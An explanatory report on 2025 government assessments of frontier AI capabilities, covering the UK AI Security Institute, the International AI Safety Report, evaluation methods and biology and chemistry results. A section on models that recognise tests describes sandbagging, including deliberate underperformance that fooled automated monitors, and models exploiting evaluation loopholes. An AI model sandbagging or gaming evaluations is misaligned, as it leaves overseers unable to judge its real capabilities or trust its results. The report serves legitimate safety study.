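# Government and international assessments of frontier AI capabilities in 2025: biology, chemistry, cyber and autonomy

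## Who assessed frontier AI in 2025, and what were they asked to find out?

Assessments of frontier AI try to determine what the most capable AI models can do, and above all whether they could help someone cause serious harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at its release. In 2025 that mostly meant large language models, which answer questions, write software and, with suitable tools, carry out multi-step tasks. The companies that build these models test them before release, but governments wanted their own assessments, and two official efforts provided them in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, published the Frontier AI Trends Report, based on its own tests of more than 30 systems. For the International AI Safety Report, over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio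 synthesised published research. The first edition appeared in January 2025, followed by two updates in the autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

Both efforts date from November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration singled out misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control as risks of frontier AI. The second edition of the International Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says ministers face an "evidence dilemma" because capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

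### The AI Security Institute

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the industry trade association techUK. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is not a regulator, and its work with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary on both sides. In an October 2024 post, AISI said it had concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general capability. It also argued that the state should do some of this testing because a government evaluator can bring national-security expertise. That expertise matters most for weapons, where judging whether a model's answer would really help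 an attacker takes knowledge that states guard closely.

AISI began testing in November 2023, but the public saw little of the results for two years. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that they went mainly to other parts of government and to the AI companies. As exceptions, AISI's index of posts lists a snapshot of methods and results from May 2024 and two evaluations done with its American counterpart late that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. These were separate assessments of particular models, so outsiders could not draw a trend from them.

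AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was meant to fill that gap. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025 and reports on cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomy, the precursors of loss of control, safeguards (the measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model) and effects on society. AISI states in the report that it is not a forecast, a literature review or a ranking of developers, and most of the results are aggregates. In the accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government adds that the findings describe performance in controlled tests, not present real-world risk, and that the report makes no policy recommendations. This restriction does not apply to AISI's other work, and on 12 October 2026 the institute published its view of the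 technical practices that developers most urgently need.

AISI is independent of the companies it tests but not of the UK government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and the minister for AI presented the findings alongside her. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the report will inform policy decisions and that AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. These ties don't make the measurements wrong, but they do mean that the same government decides what to test, publish and withhold. The report leaves out the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

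The American counterpart has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted the change as a sign of the Trump administration's priority on innovation. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and continued to do evaluations. NIST's website now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is an executive order of 29 September 2026, described in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Publications from before this second change use the older name.

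CAISI's tasks only partly overlap with AISI's. According to NIST, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, and represents US interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The two institutes still test models together, and in July 2026 they published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download).

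### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International Report after the governments at Bletchley asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio has chaired it throughout. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

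An Expert Advisory Panel connects the work to governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists representatives nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for that edition. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, although most of the leading developers are American.

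The panel gives only technical feedback. A writing team of over 30 people drafts the text, and outside specialists comment on early versions. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, a group of senior academic advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. For the 2026 edition, the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies whose products the report discusses could comment before publication. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they and the chair have full discretion over the content. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any supporting government.

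Like the Trends Report, the International Report makes no policy recommendations. This rule probably helps a panel with nominees from China, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and the EU work on one document, since its members can agree that a capability exists without agreeing on what to do about it. The drawback is that the report doesn't define what level of capability would be unacceptable.

Britain stayed involved after commissioning the International Report. AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated, and nine of the fourteen secretariat members named in the 2026 edition come from AISI. The secretariat provides operational support, and nothing in the published arrangements gives it a say over the conclusions. Even so, the two reports are more closely linked than their titles suggest. Where the International Report draws on AISI's published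 tests, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### The sequence of publications

The first edition was out of date within months. In the foreword to *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two interim reports, Bengio wrote that AI was changing too fast for one report a year to follow. The chair and the two lead writers gave a fuller explanation to the news site Transformer the day the update came out, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). They wrote that reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications when the January edition went to press. These models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. By October every major general-purpose model used the approach. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over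 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% within the year.

The resulting run of documents is as follows.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | International Report, first edition | What general-purpose AI can do and the risks it poses, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
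| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 18 December 2025 | AISI's Trends Report | Two years of AISI's own test results |
| 3 February 2026 | International Report, second edition | "Emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of capability |

Neither Key Update is a complete assessment. The October update covers the autumn 2025 evidence on biology and cyber attack. The November update covers methods for preventing misuse and the ways companies manage risk, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second full edition then narrowed the scope of the series by dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement a new United Nations panel with a wider remit.

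That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is separate from the International Report, but the two are easy to confuse because Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* describes the panel's preliminary report, issued in the summer of 2026, which covers seven themes ranging from healthcare to human rights. The panel expects to publish a fuller report in 2027.

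Neither series had a direct successor by late October 2026. The British government said in December 2025 that the Trends Report was becoming a regular publication, but AISI's index lists no second edition up to 26 October 2026. No Key Update to the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report appears to have been published either. AISI has instead published results one at a time, including evaluations of the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Readers who want to know whether the 2025 findings still hold have to combine these separate results.

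### Testing and synthesis

AISI gives models tasks and reports their scores. The International Report reviews what academics, companies, non-profit organisations and governments have published, without running new tests. It assesses how strong the evidence is and notes where it conflicts or is lacking.

Each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. AISI can test models before release and track trends by giving successive generations the same tasks, but outsiders cannot rerun tests whose questions are private. The International Report is easier to check because its figures can be traced to named publications. The First Key Update, for instance, took its scores on Humanity's Last Exam from the company Scale AI. The report can also more easily set high test scores beside contrary evidence, such as models' weak performance on realistic workplace tasks. But where nobody has run a study,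 or a company has kept the results to itself, the report can only note the gap. Some of its evidence also comes from the developers themselves. The 2026 edition relies on security analyses by AI companies for its evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations.

### Developers' thresholds

Frontier developers were a third group reaching conclusions about their models over the same period. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government encouraged them to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records. Many now do so in documents known as safety frameworks. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that the developer defines in advance, with a promise of stronger safeguards if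 a model reaches them. A typical threshold might concern a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and then decides what to do about a product it hopes to sell. An outside assessment matters because it can check at least the measurements.

A developer whose model falls below the threshold can make an inability claim, the argument that the model is safe to release because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. AISI published a template for such arguments in November 2024, using offensive cyber capability as its example. An inability claim is attractive while models are weak because it needs no safeguards to support it. But one convincing demonstration of the capability defeats the claim, and the developer then has to argue that its safeguards will work. In 2025, several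 developers could neither show that their newest models would help someone build a biological weapon nor rule it out, so they added protections as a precaution.

The official reports were not designed to judge those decisions. AISI chose not to compare named models or developers in the Trends Report, so its aggregate results seldom show whether one company was right about one model. If the tests measure what they appear to measure, the results can show whether models of a given period were skilled enough that claims of inability were no longer credible.

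## How were the capabilities measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

AISI used several kinds of test because none is both quick and realistic. Automatic tests are quick enough to run on every new model but reveal little about real use, and realistic trials with human participants take too long to repeat for each release. The Trends Report lists automatically graded question sets, long written tasks, agent tasks (including cyber ranges), red-teaming by experts, human uplift studies, and studies of how AI affects its users. AISI did not use every method in every domain, and the report does not include results from all the methods.

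### Question sets and written tasks

The question sets are the quickest tests. AISI's biology and chemistry sets each contain over 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the field. The institute prefers open questions to multiple choice because a model can reach the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, and because people who consult a chatbot don't supply a list of options (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*).

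Answers are usually 100 to 400 words long, so a second language model, the autograder, grades them. It compares each answer with guidance from specialists and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "not attempted" category is useful because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. To check the autograder, experts typically grade 50 answers from any model that is much more capable than its predecessors or comes from an unfamiliar family. The team then measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Finished question sets typically scored between 0.75 and 0.90, which is good but leaves room for error on individual answers.

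A model that knows the facts may still be unable to guide someone through an experiment. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test in which the model must write full instructions for a procedure with many steps. The published example asks for a way to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. Specialists write a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, where each score adds to the requirements of the one below. An automated grader works up the scale and stops at the first requirement that the answer fails to meet. Instructions that score 5 or more count as feasible, and anything lower lacks an essential component. The grader marks each answer ten times, and the team reports the median.

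Repeated grading removes random errors but not consistent bias. When experts reviewed a small sample of petunia answers that the autograder had passed, they downgraded more than 70% of them, usually because the instructions relied on a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant) when the rubric required a named one. The experts were applying the rubric strictly, so the plans might still have worked in a laboratory. So whether a model "can write a feasible protocol" depends partly on how strictly graders apply one line of the rubric. This check dates from 2024, and AISI also tested selected protocols in a laboratory for the Trends Report. The research organisation RAND found that autograding with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. But those graders were not experts, so the finding doesn't resolve the disagreement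 between autograders and experts.

### Agents, attackers and human participants

In an agent task, the model must act to reach a goal. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to proceed through many steps. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These are scored by whether the model finds the text, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. AISI sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. The levels are approximate. The report's glossary gives an apprentice one to three years of professional experience, but its list of milestones gives less than one year.

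A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. The Trends Report gives results for the first three of nine flags in one range, and AISI tested each flag in isolation. Capturing a single flag is much easier than completing the attack. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of nine independent stages would pass all nine only about 13% of the time.

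Expert red-teaming measures a model's defences more than its capabilities. Specialists pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer has trained the model to refuse, and AISI records how long this takes them. The result depends on the specialists' skill and on which attacks are already public.

Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments want to know. One group works with a language model, while a control group has only the internet. Both get the same task and the same amount of time, sometimes several weeks. Pencharz and colleagues call this the gold standard but note that it is slow and expensive. In one study, AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the number of successes per failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean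 a success rate of about 54%, not 94%. AISI's report does not give the two groups' success rates, so readers cannot work out how much the rate increased.

### Repeats, error bars and best-so-far lines

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so AISI usually ran every task ten times per model. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts scores 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. The error bars show the standard error of the mean:

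standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the task scores and n is the number of tasks. If s were 0.4, the standard error would be 8 percentage points with 25 tasks and 4 with 100. The ten repeats make each task's score more precise but do not increase n. Learning how the model would do on other problems of the same kind requires more tasks.

The formula treats every task as independent. If several tasks are variations on one problem, a model that solves one will probably solve the rest, and the true uncertainty is larger than the error bar. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, accounted for this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) by repeatedly resampling families of tasks, then tasks within families, then individual runs, and measuring how much the result changed. Neither method deals with the more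 serious uncertainty about whether the tasks resemble the activity people are worried about.

Many of AISI's charts have a stepped line that follows the best model so far. It rises when a new model beats all earlier ones and otherwise stays flat. This suits a report about what the most capable AI can do, but it doesn't show how the typical model performs. The line also partly reflects luck, because among several equally good models, the one with the luckiest runs sets the record. AISI warns against over-interpreting small differences.

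AISI's charts place each model at its original release date, although for some models from before 2025 AISI tested a later version. Some of the early scores may therefore be too high, which would make later progress look slower than it was.

### Scores relative to an expert baseline

An expert baseline is the score that human specialists get on the same test. AISI reports that models now exceed it by up to 60% on open-ended questions and by almost 90% on troubleshooting (advising on experiments that have gone wrong). AISI sets the expert baseline at 1.0 in the PDF edition's charts, so these percentages are relative to the experts' score, not percentage points added to it.

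| Test | Experts' score | Models relative to experts | Models' score if a ratio | Models' score if added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, 2022 | 38% | 40% lower | 23% | −2% (impossible) |
| Biology questions, 2025 | 38% | 60% higher | 61% | 98% |
| Biology troubleshooting, 2025 | 44% | almost 90% higher | almost 84% | almost 134% (impossible) |

In 2025, the best models scored 1.6 times the experts' 38% on the biology questions, or about 61% correct (0.38 × 1.6 = 0.608). That is a large lead, but the models still got about 39% of the questions wrong.

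Ratios also make different tests hard to compare. A model that answered every question correctly would score 2.6 times the baseline in biology but only 2.1 times in chemistry, where experts scored 48%.

The comparison with experts depends heavily on who they were and how hard they tried. AISI used people with doctorates in biology or chemistry, or equivalent professionals, such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that when they paid participants per answer, with a bonus for correct ones, some typed a short wrong answer to hard questions and moved on. They found that working with people they already knew helped. If the biology experts had scored 45% instead of 38%, the same models would have been 35% above the baseline instead of 60%. AISI also consults the users of its results before deciding whom to test, so its choice of baseline reflects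 what officials would find worrying.

### Time horizons

Test scores have a ceiling, so they stop being informative once models answer nearly everything. METR's alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The method has three steps. Kwa and colleagues first gathered 170 software and research tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task. Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

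p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the agent's probability of success and t is the time a human needs for the task. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. Fitting the formula to an agent's results gives h and β for that agent. When a task takes humans exactly h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

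A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour fails about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, so it can't be relied on for work of that length. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, this model reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person 12 minutes. The curve relating success to task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model would also complete about 20% of five-hour tasks. That success rate may be no use to an employer, but it could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly at little cost.

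The human times are less reliable than they look. They average only successful attempts, and people succeeded in just 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. The times also depend on who did the work. On a small set of METR's own unpublished coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts all models' horizons in the same direction.

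If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. AISI reported a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks in 2025, which gives growth of 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times, a year. AISI's 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Over two years, the first estimate gives growth of 8 times and the second about 34 times, so an error of a few months in the doubling time greatly changes a forecast.

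The cyber estimates rely on little data for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or longer, and few people have been timed on them. Across the whole suite, AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used specialists' estimates for the rest. Dropping any single model from the calculation changed the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar result from an outside team, Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. This makes it unlikely that the rapid growth is due only to AISI's choice of tasks, although any flaw in the method would affect both estimates.

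### Why the scores may be too low

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, and evaluators can always do more of it. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests by training them further on examples of the task. It also doesn't give them the maximum computing time per answer, and it doesn't always build a scaffold specifically for the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is free to do all of this.

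Over two weeks, AISI researchers improved the scaffold around one leading model: its standing instructions, its tool for running commands and its way of handling longer tasks. With the same underlying model, the success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) that the original needed. An attacker who made the same improvements could reduce token use by as much.

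It is unclear how far the gain would carry over to new problems. AISI reports it on its "development set" in the main text, but in a note under the chart it describes the development tasks as separate from those in the comparison. If the researchers measured the gain on tasks they had used for tuning, part of it could come from fitting the scaffold to those tasks. But scaffolds have also helped on SWE-bench, a public software engineering benchmark. In late 2024, the best ones from outside developers raised the success rate by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. The gap has since narrowed.

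Evaluators sometimes deliberately limit how well models can perform. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens when measuring cyber time horizons, so that it can compare old and new models. On its cyber ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

All this is a particular problem for claims that a model cannot do something. A low score shows that one team, with its own scaffold and budget, failed to get the model to succeed. Another team may do better a month later with the same model.

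### Why the scores may be too high

Contamination is the best-known reason. If a model's training data included the questions or answers, the model may recall a solution without being able to solve similar problems. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, takes its tasks from large open-source projects whose code anyone can read. AISI reduces the risk by keeping its biology and chemistry questions private, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe additional checks for memorised material.

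Simplified tasks probably matter more for AISI's results. The networks in its cyber ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The self-replication tests are simplified too, and AISI says success on them does not guarantee real-world success. Outside a test, a model would also have to carry out the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

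To test how much realism matters, Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. Simplified tests may therefore overestimate what a model can do today but still get the direction and rough speed of progress right. This conclusion is firmest for software, which METR studied, and weaker for laboratory biology, which involves physical skill and weeks of trial and error.

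Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results seem to overstate how useful AI systems are in practice. They also report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. A model that satisfies the scoring software without doing the task gets too high a score, unless someone catches this by reading the record of what it did.

### Models that recognise a test

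The model itself could also distort a result by behaving differently when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness, and according to Bengio and colleagues, it became more common in models during 2025. The most serious distortion is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. A model that sandbagged on a test of dangerous skills could appear harmless and be released to the public without the safeguards it needed.

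When researchers instructed models to underperform on dangerous tasks, some did so while maintaining their performance on harmless ones, occasionally subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier can underperform subtly on request.

It is harder to establish whether any model sandbags unprompted. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of sandbagging. The monitor found no transcript in which a model planned to do badly on purpose, although a few showed a model recognising the test and changing its behaviour. Even if the monitor were perfect and the transcripts independent, finding nothing in 2,700 would only rule out rates above roughly one in 900 (at 95% confidence). The monitor was imperfect and depended on models writing out their reasoning in a readable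 form, so it would miss a model that underperformed without stating its intention.

AISI has also tried probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models at every level of task difficulty. On a larger model with a more complex task, both the probes and the monitors became less accurate. One likely reason is that models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and these look much like deliberate ones.

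The search is therefore reassuring about the 2025 models but much less so about later ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Unnamed models and withheld tasks

AISI's decision not to name models in the Trends Report may make companies more willing to provide access before release, but it prevents readers from comparing AISI's score for a model with the developer's own, or telling whether one company's models lead in every domain. Two systems with very different safeguards may appear only as Model A and Model B. Readers can guess which model is which from the release dates on the charts, but several companies often release models within weeks of each other.

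Withholding the details of high-risk tasks is easier to defend, since publishing them could help attackers and would contaminate the questions. But without those details, readers cannot judge whether a task captures a difficult step in building a weapon or only sounds alarming. They have to infer the quality of the hidden tests from the ones AISI has described, such as the petunia task.

AISI has since been more open about which models it tests, at least in cyber security. It named Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in its 2026 results, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in an evaluation of open-weight models. Readers can compare those scores with the developers' own claims, which they cannot do for the 2025 results.

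## How much did AI models improve at biology and chemistry?

By late 2025, the best AI models scored higher than specialists with doctorates on most of AISI's written tests in biology and chemistry. They could answer difficult questions, write workable laboratory instructions and advise on experiments that had gone wrong. They were weaker at longer design tasks, where a mistake at any stage spoils the result. Evaluators have tested models much more thoroughly in biology than in chemistry.

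### The position in January 2025

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described how language models improved between May and September 2024. In May, the laboratory plans they wrote were not significantly better than plans people compiled from the internet. In September, OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. In OpenAI's own tests, evaluators rated o1's plans for biological threats above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. Accuracy at finding errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%.

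The steepest rise was on questions about how a biological weapon might be released. GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, got 15% of these right, and o1 got 80%. OpenAI did not publish the details of this test, so the International Report could not assess how well it reflected the practical difficulties.

A preference of 80% means that evaluators usually liked one document better than another, but it doesn't show whether either set of instructions would have worked. Models also left out crucial safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats, and raised its rating of the biological risk from low to medium. It did not test whether the model was useful to novices. All the o1 results came from OpenAI, which built the model, so outside measurement was needed.

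### AISI's question sets

In an early measurement in May 2024, AISI (2024) gave five language models more than 600 private questions written by experts. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that the questions covered biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology, and that the human experts who also answered them had web search and up to an hour. Three of the models did about as well as the experts, and a fourth did slightly worse. The fifth gave many answers that were incomplete or only partly correct.

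The Trends Report tracks models' scores over time on the biology and chemistry question sets described earlier. In 2022, models scored well below the biology experts. The first model passed them in the first quarter of 2024, which is consistent with the rough parity in the May 2024 snapshot, and by 2025 the best models scored 60% above them.

AISI's main results in the two subjects are as follows.

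| Test | Experts' score | When a model first passed | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | First quarter of 2024 | 60% above experts |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 | Above experts; AISI's text gives no figure |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Mid-2024, for troubleshooting in general | Almost 90% above experts |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Mid-2024, for troubleshooting in general | Above experts; AISI's text gives no figure |
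| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Second quarter of 2025, on two tasks | Above experts on two tasks |
| Laboratory protocols (three tasks) | Pass mark of 5 out of 10 | Late 2024 | Detailed and accurate on a range of tasks |

The question sets mostly test what a model knows and how well it can reason about that knowledge. Both are useful to a scientist, but AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give. The other tests come closer to measuring that kind of support.

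### Writing protocols and rescuing experiments

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A human expert needs several hours to write a good one, because it has to cover every stage and anticipate what could go wrong. AISI asked models to write protocols for three procedures that have both legitimate and harmful uses, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Automated graders scored the protocols on the ten-point rubric described earlier.

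In late 2024, models first produced protocols that the graders judged feasible. AISI then had a selection of protocols carried out in a laboratory to check whether the rubric scores could be trusted, and found that the protocols were feasible. This is some of the strongest evidence in the biology and chemistry results because it checks the scores against laboratory work. It would be stronger if AISI had reported how many protocols it checked, how it chose them and whether any failed. AISI also reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing protocols and take only seconds. Models can also adjust the level of detail to the reader, which matters because non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow.

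Even a sound protocol often fails the first time, and someone has to work out why. AISI's troubleshooting questions describe common problems of this kind, such as a contaminated culture or a strange instrument reading. A model first did better than the experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so.

The models' lead was larger on troubleshooting questions than on the biology set as a whole, almost 90% compared with 60%. This is surprising, because troubleshooting seems to be where practical experience should help people most. The models may have benefited from the many failed experiments and remedies that researchers have written up, since a model can draw on more of this material than any one person has read. The written format may also have removed part of the experts' advantage, because they couldn't examine the sample, ask what had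 been done or repeat a step, as they might at the bench. The troubleshooting questions come from the same two question sets as the general scores, so they don't provide wholly separate confirmation.

AISI added images to make its tests more like real lab work. A person who has never grown bacteria may not know how to describe what is in the dish, but can easily photograph it. The model received a picture and a question worded as a novice might ask it, for example about identifying colonies, dealing with contamination or reading test equipment. AISI repeated each task 20 times per model, twice as often as in most of its other tests.

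Until shortly before mid-2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice a doctoral student in a suitable laboratory could give. In the second quarter of 2025, a model outperformed the experts for the first time, on two of the three tasks. Models reached expert level with images about a year later than with text. AISI argues that this could significantly widen access to advice that is critical for success in the laboratory. But a photograph doesn't show how the user handled the sample beforehand, and good advice about a mistake doesn't give the user the skill to avoid repeating it.

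### Designing a plasmid

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Designing one on a computer means finding the right sequences in databases, joining them in the correct order and saving the result in a suitable format. This is routine work in genetic engineering and a good test of whether a model can carry out a task, not only answer questions. AISI gave the models web search and standard bioinformatics software.

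AISI reports results for two versions of the search stage. In the easier version, the model gets the database keys and only has to retrieve the sequences, which models now do perfectly. In the harder version, the model gets a general instruction and has to work out which sequences it needs and where to find them. Success rates on the harder version have been rising but have not reached 100%.

The models still struggled to complete a whole design. For example, they would find the pieces but join them in the wrong order. An error like this can make the entire design useless unless someone notices and corrects it. AISI nevertheless calls AI-assisted plasmid design "a major shift in capabilities" and suggests that work that used to take weeks might now take days. Models that make such errors can still save time if the user is able to check the result. In 2025, that made them more useful to people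 with some training in molecular biology than to complete beginners, although AISI expects such tools to make some tasks easier for non-specialists too.

### Chemistry

Models had outscored experts in both biology and chemistry well before AISI's Trends Report came out. AISI's labels on the report's chart of question scores date the first model above the chemistry experts to the third quarter of 2024, about half a year after biology. In the heading of its summary post, AISI says that models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in both subjects, but in the text beneath, it describes chemistry as "fast catching up". Given the dates on the chart, that phrase must refer to the size of the models' lead, which was smaller in chemistry.

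The chemistry experts scored 48% on their test, while the biology experts scored 38% on theirs. A model that answered 45% of the questions correctly in each subject would therefore be above the experts in biology and below them in chemistry. Because the two curves compare models with different groups of people on different tests, they can't be used to tell whether a model knows more biology than chemistry.

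Outside the question sets, AISI's Trends Report contains much less evidence about chemistry. One of the three published protocol tasks is in chemistry, as are some of the troubleshooting questions. All three image tasks are in bacteriology or virology, although AISI notes that models can now interpret pictures of glassware. The plasmid test is also biological, and the study of non-experts for which AISI reports a result was about recovering a virus. The report's biology results therefore range from textbook knowledge almost to practical laboratory work, but its chemistry results go no further than written advice.

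The imbalance extends beyond AISI. The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) lists, as one of the main gaps in the evidence, that chemical risks have been evaluated less than biological ones. The edition published a year earlier observed that risk assessments often focus on the worst outcomes, such as pandemics, and overlook the spread of chemical weapons and toxins.

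Biology takes priority because a contagious disease, unlike a chemical agent, can spread far beyond the people it first infects, so the worst biological case is much worse. But a chemical attack could still kill many people, and tests in biology are a poor guide to whether a model would help with one, because the two fields require different materials, equipment and skills, and governments control access to them in different ways. A model might help greatly with the hardest stage in one field and very little with the hardest stage in the other.

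The lack of chemical tests also affects decisions about safeguards. A developer that treats chemical and biological weapons as a single category of risk may add protections based on its biology results while knowing little about how well they address chemical dangers. If a model scores low in biology, the developer may conclude that the whole category is safe, even though missing chemical tests are not evidence that the chemical risk is low.

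Some of the shortage will be hard to fix. Researchers cannot make a chemical weapon to find out whether a model's advice would have worked, and even publishing a study could break national security law or a treaty. They often use harmless substitutes, such as the synthesis of a medicine. Evaluators could still test models on chemistry with images and measure how much a model helps people with harmless chemical procedures, as they have begun to do in biology.

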